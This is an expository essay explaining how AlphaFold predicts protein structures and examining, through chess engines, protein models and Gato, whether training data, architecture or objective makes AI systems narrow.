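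A protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest free energy, and its amino acid sequence determines which shape that is. In principle, a program could therefore predict the structure from the sequence alone by scoring possible shapes with an energy function and keeping the best one. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) name two obstacles in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*. An energy function that is both accurate and quick to compute is hard to write, and the number of possible shapes is astronomically large. AlphaFold 2, described by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, narrows the search with evidence from evolution.

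### Paired mutations

AlphaFold first uses standard software to search databases for related proteins, such as the same protein in other species, and to line up their sequences so that matching residues share a column. The result is called a *multiple sequence alignment*. In the invented example below, + marks a positively charged amino acid and − marks a negatively charged one.

| Related protein | Position 12 | Position 45 | Position 80 |
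|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | + |
| 2 | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | + |
| 4 | − | + | − |

Positions 12 and 45 always have opposite charges. A likely reason is that they touch in the folded protein, although they are 33 places apart in the chain. If a mutation gave both the same charge, they would repel each other and the protein would work less well, so evolution would favour a second mutation that restored the attraction. Position 80 varies independently of both.

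If + counts as 1 and − as −1, multiplying the two values in each row and adding the results gives −4 for positions 12 and 45 and 0 for positions 12 and 80. Four proteins are far too few for this to mean much, because the pattern could be due to chance, or proteins 1 and 2 could have inherited both charges from a common ancestor. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100.

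AlphaFold can also take in templates, which are the known structures of up to four related proteins.

### The Evoformer

The main part of the network, called the Evoformer, works on two tables at once. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has a cell for every pair of residues, which holds what the network has inferred about their relative positions. For a protein of 300 residues, the pair table has 90,000 cells. Every cell in both tables contains a list of numbers.

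The Evoformer has 48 blocks, each with its own weights, and every block updates both tables. To pass information from the alignment to the pair table, a block multiplies the numbers for one residue by the numbers for another and adds up the products over all the sequences. This is the same kind of sum as in the example above, except that training determines what the numbers stand for. The pair table in turn influences which residues the network relates to each other when it processes the alignment.

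Another set of updates uses triangles. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) A pair table that breaks this rule doesn't describe any possible shape. The network updates the cell for A and C using the cells for A and B and for B and C, which makes the rule easy to learn but doesn't enforce it. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold papers, draws the general lesson that designers can build what they know about a subject into the paths that information takes through a network, without imposing it as a fixed constraint.

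### The structure module

The next module converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid object with a position and an orientation. All residues start with the same position and orientation, and the module moves and rotates them over eight rounds that use the same weights. It does this without keeping the chain connected. Jumper and colleagues allowed this because a connected chain would be hard to adjust in the middle, where every change would also move the rest of the chain.

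In each round, the network uses *invariant point attention* to update its description of each residue with information from the others, taking into account their positions in space. The result stays the same if the whole protein is moved or rotated, since that doesn't change the protein's shape. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, and estimate how accurate the prediction is at each residue.

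### Measuring error in local frames

Training AlphaFold requires a numerical measure of how wrong a predicted structure is. Laying the prediction over the true structure and measuring the gaps can be misleading. Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the network gets both halves exactly right but the angle of the hinge wrong. Both halves can't be lined up with the true structure at once, so most of the protein looks wrong.

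AlphaFold's main error measure, *frame-aligned point error*, repeats the comparison once for each residue, lining up the predicted and true structures at that residue every time. It is roughly the average, over every residue k and every atom i, of

min(d, ‖R_k⁻¹(x_i − t_k) − R*_k⁻¹(x*_i − t*_k)‖).

- R_k and t_k are the predicted orientation and position of residue k, and x_i is the predicted position of atom i. The starred versions are the true ones.
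- R_k⁻¹(x_i − t_k) is the location of atom i relative to residue k.
- d is a cap, so that one badly misplaced atom can't dominate the total.

In the hinge example, comparisons between a residue and an atom in the same half give an error of zero. Only comparisons across the hinge, which are half of the total, add to the error. If the cap is 10 Å, the average error is at most 5 Å, and the network still gets credit for the two correct halves. The measure also penalises mirror images, which have all the right distances between atoms but cannot be rotated to match the real protein.

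### Recycling

AlphaFold feeds its output back into the network and runs it again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. It makes four passes through 48 blocks, so it processes each protein in 192 steps. To track how the prediction changed, the researchers trained extra structure modules to predict the protein's structure after every block. For one bacterial protein, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the pieces several times and needed nearly the full depth.

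### Training data and compute

The experimental training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, and included structures released up to 30 April 2018. Jumper and colleagues trained a first network, then used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from the experimental data.

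The new network could learn from the earlier network's predictions because it had to reproduce them from poorer inputs, with only part of the protein and fewer related sequences. AlphaZero's network improved in a similar way, by learning from its own search. Jumper and colleagues also hid or changed random letters in the alignments and trained the network to restore them, a method borrowed from language models.

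Each training example was a stretch of 256 residues, later 384. The main stage used about 10 million examples and took about a week on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors, and fine-tuning took another four days. Each run therefore used about 1,400 core-days. The developers needed several runs because they trained five final networks and chose the most confident prediction for each protein. AlQuraishi had expected DeepMind to rely on brute computing power, but concluded that careful engineering had made this unnecessary.

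### The blind test

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods in a regular competition called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to publish. Entrants submit predictions before anyone outside those laboratories has seen the structures, and independent assessors score them. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, progress was slow from the mid-1990s until 2016, and methods still failed on difficult proteins.

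At the fourteenth round, CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å in the backbone, the part of the chain that all amino acids share. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. When all atoms were counted, the errors were 1.5 Å for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 Å for the next best method. These figures cover 87 protein domains, which are sections that fold as units, and 146 entries competed. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that CASP's ranking gave AlphaFold a total of 244.0 and the second-placed group 92.1.

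The error is the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and true positions, after leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. For example, if 19 residues are off by 1 Å and one is off by 20 Å, the error is about 4.6 Å with all 20 residues and 1 Å without the outlier. Jumper and colleagues note that the trimming mostly removes flaws in the experimental data but sometimes hides real mistakes.

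To check whether AlphaFold's success at CASP14 depended on the particular proteins chosen, Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close relative in that data. The median error over whole chains was 1.46 Å. Whole chains are harder to predict than single domains because the domains must also be positioned correctly relative to one another.

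### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold with components removed and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. AlQuraishi was most surprised that removing invariant point attention, an elaborate geometric component, barely reduced accuracy as long as recycling remained. Removing both reduced it considerably. Removing recycling alone probably also caused a large drop, since Jumper and colleagues write that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy". AlQuraishi thought it made almost no difference, but a reader of his post objected that the published chart shows a large drop.

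Several other parts are partly or wholly unnecessary. The network can reach high accuracy with either of its two kinds of triangle update, though it does better with both. A final clean-up with a conventional physics program fixes distorted bonds but doesn't make the structure more accurate. For CASP14, DeepMind also averaged over several random selections from each alignment, but later found that this took eight times as much computing time and barely improved accuracy.

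AlphaFold depended much more on the evolutionary data. Jumper and colleagues reran the CASP14 proteins after removing one or both of two large databases that include sequences from soil and seawater microbes. Accuracy on CASP's 100-point scale fell by 0.4 or 0.7 points without one, depending on the database, and by 6.1 points without both, mostly because a few proteins lost more than 20 points. Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold only the sequence, with no alignment or templates. On their test proteins, it averaged 0.408 on the TM-score, which measures similarity between structures from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more usually means that two structures have the same overall fold.

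### What AlphaFold inherited

AlphaFold depended on three things that other people had spent decades building, and a new domain may have none of them.

The Protein Data Bank held the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins. Each had taken months or years of work, and at six months each the total would be about 50,000 years of laboratory time. Experiments had still covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Biologists had also collected billions of protein sequences, mostly for other purposes. DeepMind and its collaborators combined existing collections into one of the databases that AlphaFold searched, which contains 2.2 billion sequences. CASP, which began 26 years before AlphaFold 2 entered it, gave the field an agreed measure of success and a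 test that was hard to cheat on.

Not all of AlphaFold's main ideas were new, either. Earlier methods inferred contacts from paired mutations, and Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits both this statistical work and decades of experiments for AlphaFold's success. A chess programmer needs neither, because the rules of the game are enough. If a domain has neither usable rules nor an archive of solved cases, we can infer little from AlphaFold's success about whether anyone could build a specialist system for it.

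### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers removed much of the protein-specific machinery so that the model could handle so many kinds of molecule.

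For AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues cut the part that processes the alignment to four small blocks. A simpler module then works mainly on the pair table, again in 48 blocks. They replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the type used in many image generators. During training, random noise is added to the true atomic positions, and the network learns to recover them. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Abramson and colleagues also dropped the positions and orientations for each residue, the special treatment of rotation and the penalties for distorted bonds. They had found that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy without most of the structure module's complexity.

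The diffusion model tended to generate neat, plausible structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The developers greatly reduced this problem by adding training examples predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold, in which such stretches appear as long, loose loops.

AlphaFold 3 did better than specialised tools at nearly everything it was tested on. On 428 proteins with small molecules attached, it beat conventional docking programs, which search for the best fit between a molecule and a protein, even though those programs had information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. It did less well on RNA. On ten structures from the 2022 round of CASP, it beat the best AI-based entry but not the best entry that had help from human experts.

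Although these skills are closely related, some peaked early in training and began to decline while others were still improving. The developers suspected that the model was overfitting to the kinds of data that had few examples. They changed how often each kind appeared in training and chose the final version by a weighted average of the scores.

### Evidence for a learned energy function

AlphaFold could have become accurate by learning something about the physical forces that fold proteins, or by learning which shapes usually go with which families of sequences. Either way, its predictions for ordinary proteins would be much the same.

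Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold 2 learned an energy function, by which they mean a score that is best near the true structure. In their account, the network uses the alignment to find roughly the right shape, and its later layers then adjust that shape towards the lowest energy nearby, as a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it lands in. They do not claim that AlphaFold computes the real free energy.

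They tested this by withholding the alignment. For 133 proteins, they had thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, with the decoy's own sequence blanked out and most of its side chains removed. They then scored the decoy by combining AlphaFold's confidence with how closely its output matched the decoy. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' quality, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a neural network made for judging structures, and 0.760 for the energy function of Rosetta, a physics-inspired program.

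AlphaFold could therefore recognise good structures for proteins it couldn't fold without an alignment. The result also held for CASP14 proteins, which were newer than AlphaFold's training data, so memory of particular structures can't easily explain it. Roney and Ovchinnikov then used the score to search for structures without an alignment, with one copy of AlphaFold proposing shapes and another judging them. The search clearly improved the prediction for 50 of 123 proteins, though it sometimes got stuck on a bad shape.

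Still, all the sequences in the ranking test came from real proteins. AlphaFold might have ranked the decoys using only patterns typical of natural proteins, and this might fail on a sequence that evolution would never produce.

### Tests with ruined binding sites

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) took a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and changed the 11 residues that touch the ATP. They then ran the altered protein through AlphaFold 3 and three similar models.

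In one version, they replaced all 11 residues with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains holding ATP in place. All four models still put ATP in the same pocket. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should have filled the pocket completely. Some models moved ATP partly, but their predictions still favoured the old site, and two left it entirely inside. Atoms overlapped in several of the predicted structures. In a third version, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity, and the models again left ATP where it had been.

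The glycine test is weaker evidence than it looks. Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with detailed physical simulations, in which ATP was bound to the normal protein 61% of the time and to the glycine version 42% of the time. It was therefore reasonable to predict that ATP would stay in the glycine version's pocket. ATP was never bound to the other two versions in the simulations, so the same prediction was wrong for them.

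AlphaFold 3 made the same mistake on a larger set of 285 proteins with molecules attached. Among its confident predictions, it put the molecule in its original position 78% of the time for unaltered proteins and 42% to 52% of the time after the researchers had destroyed the binding site. The models responded to some changes, however. When Masters and colleagues gave part of the ATP molecule a strong positive charge, which the pocket should repel, AlphaFold 3 moved the molecule partly out of the pocket.

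Masters and colleagues suggest that their result arises because changing 11 residues hardly affects the database search, so the altered protein probably gets the same alignment and templates as the original. If so, their result is compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's. AlphaFold may have learned a useful score for structures that guides its predictions when there is no alignment but is outweighed when there is one. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, since Roney and Ovchinnikov tested AlphaFold 2 on protein shapes, while Masters and colleagues mostly tested AlphaFold 3 on attached molecules.

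Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, provide more evidence that the alignment matters here. They compared AlphaFold 3's predictions for 200 proteins before and after making mutations likely to be disruptive. With 40% of the residues changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, which is built on a protein language model and uses no alignment, changed its predictions after far fewer mutations. Nobody measured how the mutated proteins actually fold, and some might keep their shape, so the study shows how little AlphaFold 3's predictions change but not exactly how often they are wrong. Feldman and colleagues lean towards memorised structures as the explanation. But proteins with and without relatives in the training data behaved alike,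 which is evidence against a simple version of that view.

*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* offers the most plausible interpretation, concluding that AlphaFold has probably learned an energy function that resembles nature's only near the shapes that proteins actually settle into. This fits both sets of results. It also means that AlphaFold's skill is narrower than understanding how proteins fold, much as a chess engine's skill is narrower than knowing chess. A biologist would see immediately that the pocket in the phenylalanine version was full.

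### Proteins that switch shape

Some proteins have more than one shape. Part of a fold-switching protein can change dramatically, for example from a coil to a flat sheet, either spontaneously or in response to a signal. Predicting both shapes was still difficult in 2026. AlphaFold tends to confidently predict the dominant shape and miss the other.

*AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes* reports more than 280,000 AlphaFold 2 predictions for 93 fold-switching proteins, which can take two shapes. AlphaFold 2 predicted both shapes for only 23 of them, although both shapes of all 93 were probably in its training data and an ordinary sequence search would have found them all. Of eight fold-switching proteins outside the training data, it got one right, and that one was related to a protein in the training data. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions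 of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, included AlphaFold 3 and found a higher success rate of 35%, but traced some of the successes to memorised structures.

Feldman and colleagues found the same insensitivity to mutations in AlphaFold 3's predictions for 15 single-chain fold switchers. When they mutated the residues that laboratory experiments had linked to the switch, the predicted structures hardly changed until mutation reached about 40%.

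The training objective explains part of this. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, not a range of shapes with their probabilities. Researchers have tried to get AlphaFold to predict the second shape by giving it fewer related sequences, which weakens the evidence for the dominant one. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* notes that with fewer than about 30 sequences, the predictions may become less accurate overall.

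## Which ingredient makes a system narrow

Stockfish, AlphaZero and AlphaFold each do one thing but otherwise have little in common, so the parts that distinguish them are unlikely to be what makes all three narrow.

A system could be narrow because of its *architecture* (how the network is put together), its *data* (the examples it learns from) or its *objective* (the quantity that training reduces, such as the gap between AlphaZero's predicted result and the real one). Ideally, a researcher would change one of these ingredients, leave the other two alone and check whether the system was still narrow. Few published comparisons are that clean, but several are close enough to be useful.

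### Chess without the chess machinery

Chess networks usually have an *inductive bias*, an assumption about the problem built into their design. AlphaZero's layers, for example, are built on the assumption that neighbouring squares matter most. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, has much weaker built-in assumptions. It takes a string of symbols, called tokens, and learns from the data which tokens should influence which others.

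Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained an ordinary transformer only on chess. They took the positions from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second per move. This gave them 15.3 billion scored moves, which would take about 24 years to compute one at a time.

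Their largest transformer has 270 million weights and a design similar to Llama, Meta's family of language models. It receives a position as a string of 77 characters, together with one possible move, and returns a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chances. The program repeats this for every legal move, without searching ahead, and plays the one with the highest average chance of winning.

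Against people on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess), which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Memory can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs, it reached only 2299. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five and sometimes made aimless moves in won positions, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move once victory was practically certain.

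Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, got a similar result with a smaller chess-only transformer, whose rating they estimated at 2680. They trained each model only once and rated it against weakened versions of Stockfish, so the figure is rough and not comparable with human ratings. Like the larger transformer, this one can only play chess, so replacing the specialised design with a generic one did not make the system broader.

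### Proteins without the protein machinery

Researchers have also removed much of AlphaFold's special design. In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues built ESMFold, which replaces AlphaFold's alignment of related sequences with a protein language model. They trained this model on strings of amino acids, much as others train language models on text. It can supply some of the alignment's evolutionary information without a database search, so ESMFold is about ten times faster than AlphaFold 2. ESMFold keeps AlphaFold's table of residue pairs.

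Apple's SimpleFold (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by removing the alignment, the pair table, the triangle updates and the geometric modules, leaving standard transformer blocks of the kind used in image generators. It starts with atoms in random positions and moves them gradually into place. Its designers randomly rotated the training structures so that the network would learn that rotating a protein leaves its shape unchanged, instead of building that fact in.

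The table gives average TM-scores, where 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 is a benchmark of 183 proteins, and the CASP14 figures cover 70 proteins from the competition that AlphaFold 2 won.

| System | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The generic design nearly matches AlphaFold 2 on the easier benchmark but remains well behind on the harder one. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to AlphaFold 2's use of templates and partly to its training objective.

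SimpleFold also relies on earlier models more than its name suggests. It gets its description of each sequence from an existing protein language model with 3 billion weights. Its largest version also trained on nearly 9 million structures that other programs had predicted, roughly 25 times as many as AlphaFold 2 used. AlphaFold produced many of these, so the generic network learned partly from the specialised one's predictions. SimpleFold is still narrow, because it only predicts protein structures.

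### Changing the objective

Ruoss and colleagues provide the neatest test of the objective's role. They trained three versions of a network to predict the value of each move, the value of each position, or the move Stockfish would choose, and all three can play only chess. The architecture and the source of the positions stayed almost the same. In these smaller trials, the versions solved 83%, 78% and 66% of a set of chess puzzles, respectively. Much of the gap probably comes from the amount of data, because scoring every legal move produces far more examples than recording the best one.

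Removing the teacher is a larger change. *BT4*, a transformer from the Leela Chess Zero project, learned by self-play, as AlphaZero did. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that it plays at grandmaster level without search, using only its first guess at the best move. Imitating Stockfish and winning at self-play are very different objectives, but both produced strong chess players with no other skills.

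Other researchers retrained AlphaFold 2 with a different objective, which was to generate a range of shapes instead of one best answer. Wang and colleagues report that the retrained model, AlphaFlow, scored 0.740 on the CASP14 proteins, against 0.845 for the original. They think the benchmark favours the original because it contains only one correct structure per protein. Retraining changed which protein problems the network was good at, but it still worked only on proteins.

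General-purpose language models are trained to predict the next token, but this objective does not guarantee breadth either. Junkin and Nathanson trained a small transformer with the same objective on written records of chess games, and the result was a chess player with an estimated rating of about 2000.

### Changing the data

Transformers trained to predict the next token become general-purpose language models when the training data is a huge, varied collection of text. The comparison with chess transformers is the most important in this section, but also one of the loosest, because a language model is usually much bigger, trains for longer and has a vocabulary that covers ordinary words.

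In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks. It played Atari video games, captioned images, chatted, moved simulated robots and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The team converted words, image patches, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into the same kind of token sequence so that one network could handle them all. Most of the training examples were recordings of specialist systems, and Gato learned to predict their next actions.

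Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where a random player gets 0% and the specialist whose recordings it was trained on gets 100%. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It scored 75% on the hardest of a series of instruction-following puzzles, while two earlier systems trained on that puzzle alone scored 77% and 90%. Its conversation was often superficial or factually wrong, though text made up less than 7% of its training mix.

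DeepMind also trained a network with Gato's architecture and size on 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human at 44 of the games, whereas Gato matched or beat the average human at 23. This is close to an ideal experiment because the main difference was the training data. Replacing Gato's broad mixture of data with Atari recordings produced an Atari specialist instead of a mediocre performer of hundreds of tasks.

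It is less clear why Gato was worse at Atari. Those 51 games made up 9.5% of its training mix, so it may have seen too little of them. The same weights also had to handle hundreds of other tasks, and training on some of those may have hurt its Atari play. Reed and colleagues suspected that a larger network would do better, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

Gato was still the decision-making system trained on the most diverse set of tasks in early 2025, according to *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025). *RoboCat* (2023) describes its more specialised successor in robotics, a transformer of about the same size trained by largely the same procedure on 253 tasks, all of them for robot arms. Its developers used a narrower set of training data, and the resulting system handled a narrower range of tasks.

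### The comparisons side by side

| Ingredient changed | Comparison | What stayed roughly the same | What else differed | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Ruoss and colleagues' transformer instead of a specialised chess engine | Chess positions in, chess moves out | Stockfish scored the training moves | Still narrow |
| Architecture | SimpleFold instead of AlphaFold 2 | Protein sequence in, atomic positions out | Objective, amount of training data | Still narrow |
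| Objective | Predicting Stockfish's move instead of the value of each move | Network design, source of the positions | Number of examples | Still narrow |
| Objective | Self-play instead of imitating Stockfish | Transformer, chess | Network details, positions seen | Still narrow |
| Data | Gato's 604 tasks instead of 51 Atari games | Architecture, size, learning from recordings | Amount of Atari training | Much broader |
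| Data | Varied text instead of chess records | Transformer, next-token prediction | Size, amount of data, vocabulary | General-purpose |

In the six comparisons, only the changes in data made a system broader. That is too few to rule out an exception, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect this pattern.

### How training on one task affects another

When a network trains on several tasks, training reduces a weighted sum of their losses:

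L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ).

Here θ is all the network's weights, L₁ is the loss on the first task, which measures how badly the network does it, and w₁ is that task's importance in the mix. Reed and colleagues set Gato's mix by hand. In a language model, a task's importance depends mostly on how much of the text involves it.

The gradient ∇Lᵢ is a list with one number for each of the network's weights. Each number measures how fast the loss on task i would rise if that weight increased. Training therefore moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇Lᵢ, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Over such a short distance, the loss on another task j changes almost in a straight line, which gives

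change in Lⱼ ≈ −η ∇Lᵢ·∇Lⱼ.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) define transfer as a positive product, where learning one example improves performance on the other, and interference as a negative product, where learning one example damages performance on the other. They define both for pairs of examples, but *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) notes that the same derivation works for tasks or whole datasets.

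Suppose a network has only two weights, the chess gradient is (2, 1), the learning rate is 0.01 and every loss starts at 1. One step of chess training lowers the chess loss by 0.01 × (2² + 1²) = 0.05. The same step would change the losses on three other tasks, with invented gradients, as follows.

| Other task | Gradient | Product with (2, 1) | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.97 |
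| Translation | (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1.00 |
| Poetry | (−1, −1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | 1.03 |

If the network trains on chess and poetry with equal weight, their gradients add up to (1, 0). A step against this sum lowers the chess loss by 0.02 and raises the poetry loss by 0.01, so the total loss falls even though poetry gets worse. If poetry counts double and nothing else changes, the sum becomes (0, −1), and a step against it raises the chess loss by 0.01 and lowers the poetry loss by 0.01.

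In real networks, the products can be close to zero or negative. *Frequency Switching Mechanism for Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) measured gradients for several tasks that shared part of one network and found them nearly at right angles, so the products were close to zero. The method it tested seemed to give each task its own region of the shared weights. Negative products appear in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025), where networks learned different pairs of digits, or data on different groups of airlines, one after another. Training on each new pair or group partly undid what the network had learned from earlier ones.

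The formula describes a single small training step, but a skill depends on millions of them. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) adds up the products over the whole of training. If the total is positive, the paper's upper limit on how much the network forgets is lower. The actual amount of forgetting may be below that limit, and the products can change as the network learns, so nobody can predict a finished model's skills from its gradients at the start of training.

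### Why a specialist stays narrow

A specialist system trains on only one task. A chess engine's training never computes a gradient for poetry, so its weights move towards poetry only if that skill happens to overlap with chess. Interference between skills does no harm, because the engine has no other skill to lose.

A single network trained on broad text has to compromise between thousands of tasks. But spelling, grammar and following an argument are useful for nearly all of them, so many of the gradients probably point in similar directions. This would help explain the general capability factor. If training on law improves reading and training on reading improves biology, models will tend to be good or bad at all three together, even if no single capacity is responsible. This is only a plausible guess, because the factor studies did not measure gradients.

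With AlphaZero, DeepMind avoided the compromise by training a separate network for each game. Networks that share no weights can neither interfere with nor help one another. Riemer and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which sharing more weights increases the potential for both effects.

Experiments with Gato suggest that the effects of earlier training vary a great deal between tasks. Reed and colleagues trained a smaller version of Gato without four tasks, then taught it those tasks from a limited number of demonstrations. For comparison, they taught the same tasks to a network that had seen only text and images, and to one that started from random weights.

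- For collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, earlier training on text and images helped, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural.
- For swinging up a pole on a moving cart, it made no difference.
- For an assembly task with a simulated robot arm, it did harm.
- For the Atari game Boxing, the network that started from random weights did best of all, ahead of even the one that had trained on every other kind of data.

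Transfer could be very large between closely related tasks. The block-stacking examples in Gato's original training always had the robot put a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

### What special architecture is for

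If data decide whether a system is narrow, special architecture may mainly be a way to reach high skill with less computation. The chess evidence fits this well. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes a transformer adapted to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it about the size of their own plain transformer play better and need less computation. One version recognises a fortress as a draw and finds the only move that holds it.

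Plain transformers also reached a high level, but mostly with help that took a lot of computation. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on Stockfish's evaluations, and they note that this method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than it. BT4 is better evidence because it had no stronger engine to copy, although its self-play training used search. In chess, the specialized parts save computation but don't seem necessary for grandmaster strength.

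For proteins, the evidence only partly supports the claim that scale can replace special design. More data and more weights made SimpleFold better, but it is still far behind AlphaFold 2 on the CASP14 proteins. It also needed structures predicted by AlphaFold and ESMFold, which did not exist when work on AlphaFold 2 began. A generic network with only the experimental archive to learn from might never have reached AlphaFold's accuracy, in which case the special design did more than save money. A medium-sized version of SimpleFold trained on the experimental structures alone generally did worse than the versions trained on more data.

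### Limits on inputs and outputs

Architecture can be enough to make a system narrow, because a network's input and output formats can limit it whatever data it trains on, as Stockfish's and AlphaZero's do. But replacing a specialised architecture with a general one does not by itself make the system broad. The developers also have to supply broad data and a format that can represent it, such as Gato's shared token stream.

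Limiting a network's outputs does not limit what it learns. The protein language model inside ESMFold and SimpleFold was trained only to fill in missing amino acids, but it learned enough about protein structure that researchers could build accurate structure predictors on top of it. Similarly, if a developer trained a network on broad text and then let it answer only yes or no, the system would look narrow but keep most of its general knowledge. Someone with access to the weights could probably bring that knowledge out by attaching a new output.

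So limited data are the more dependable cause of narrowness. A transformer trained only on chess has no hidden knowledge of law that a new output could reveal. Changing the proportions of the training mix is therefore also an obvious way to intervene in a broad model. Data filtering, which removes chosen material before training, is the extreme case, where a weight in the sum is set to zero. Filtering may not remove a skill, though, because under the formula a task with no weight of its own can still improve if other tasks push the network in the same direction.

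Junkin and Nathanson took a Llama model already trained on general text and trained it further on chess positions. Before the chess training, it chose Stockfish's preferred move 0.6% of the time. That is worse than guessing among the roughly 30 legal moves, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Afterwards it chose that move 58% of the time, and they estimated its rating at 2630, only 50 points below their chess-only transformer. They tested it only on chess, so their results don't show whether it kept its other skills or had become, in practice, another chess engine.

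## Chess as a test case in general-purpose language models

Junkin and Nathanson deliberately trained their Llama model to play chess. In September 2023, OpenAI released a model meant for ordinary English text that turned out to play chess far better than OpenAI's strongest model did. It is probably the clearest case of a language model being much better at one skill than at others.

### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

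Slatton (2023) estimated that the new model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at around 1800 Elo. It readily beat Stockfish weakened to a 1700 rating and lost respectably at the next setting, rated 2000. Slatton had earlier tried GPT-4 with long instructions and descriptions of the board, hoping for about 1000 Elo, but it lost badly to an engine that looked only one half-move ahead. Yet GPT-4 was the best general-purpose model of the time. The research organisation Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, ranks it first for roughly a year from its release in March 2023.

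A language model can play chess by continuing an unfinished game record. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the moves so far, under a heading that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and used the text it predicted as its next move. The model had to work out from the list of moves where every piece stood. Over at least a few thousand moves it never made an illegal one, and it beat Carlini, a casual player.

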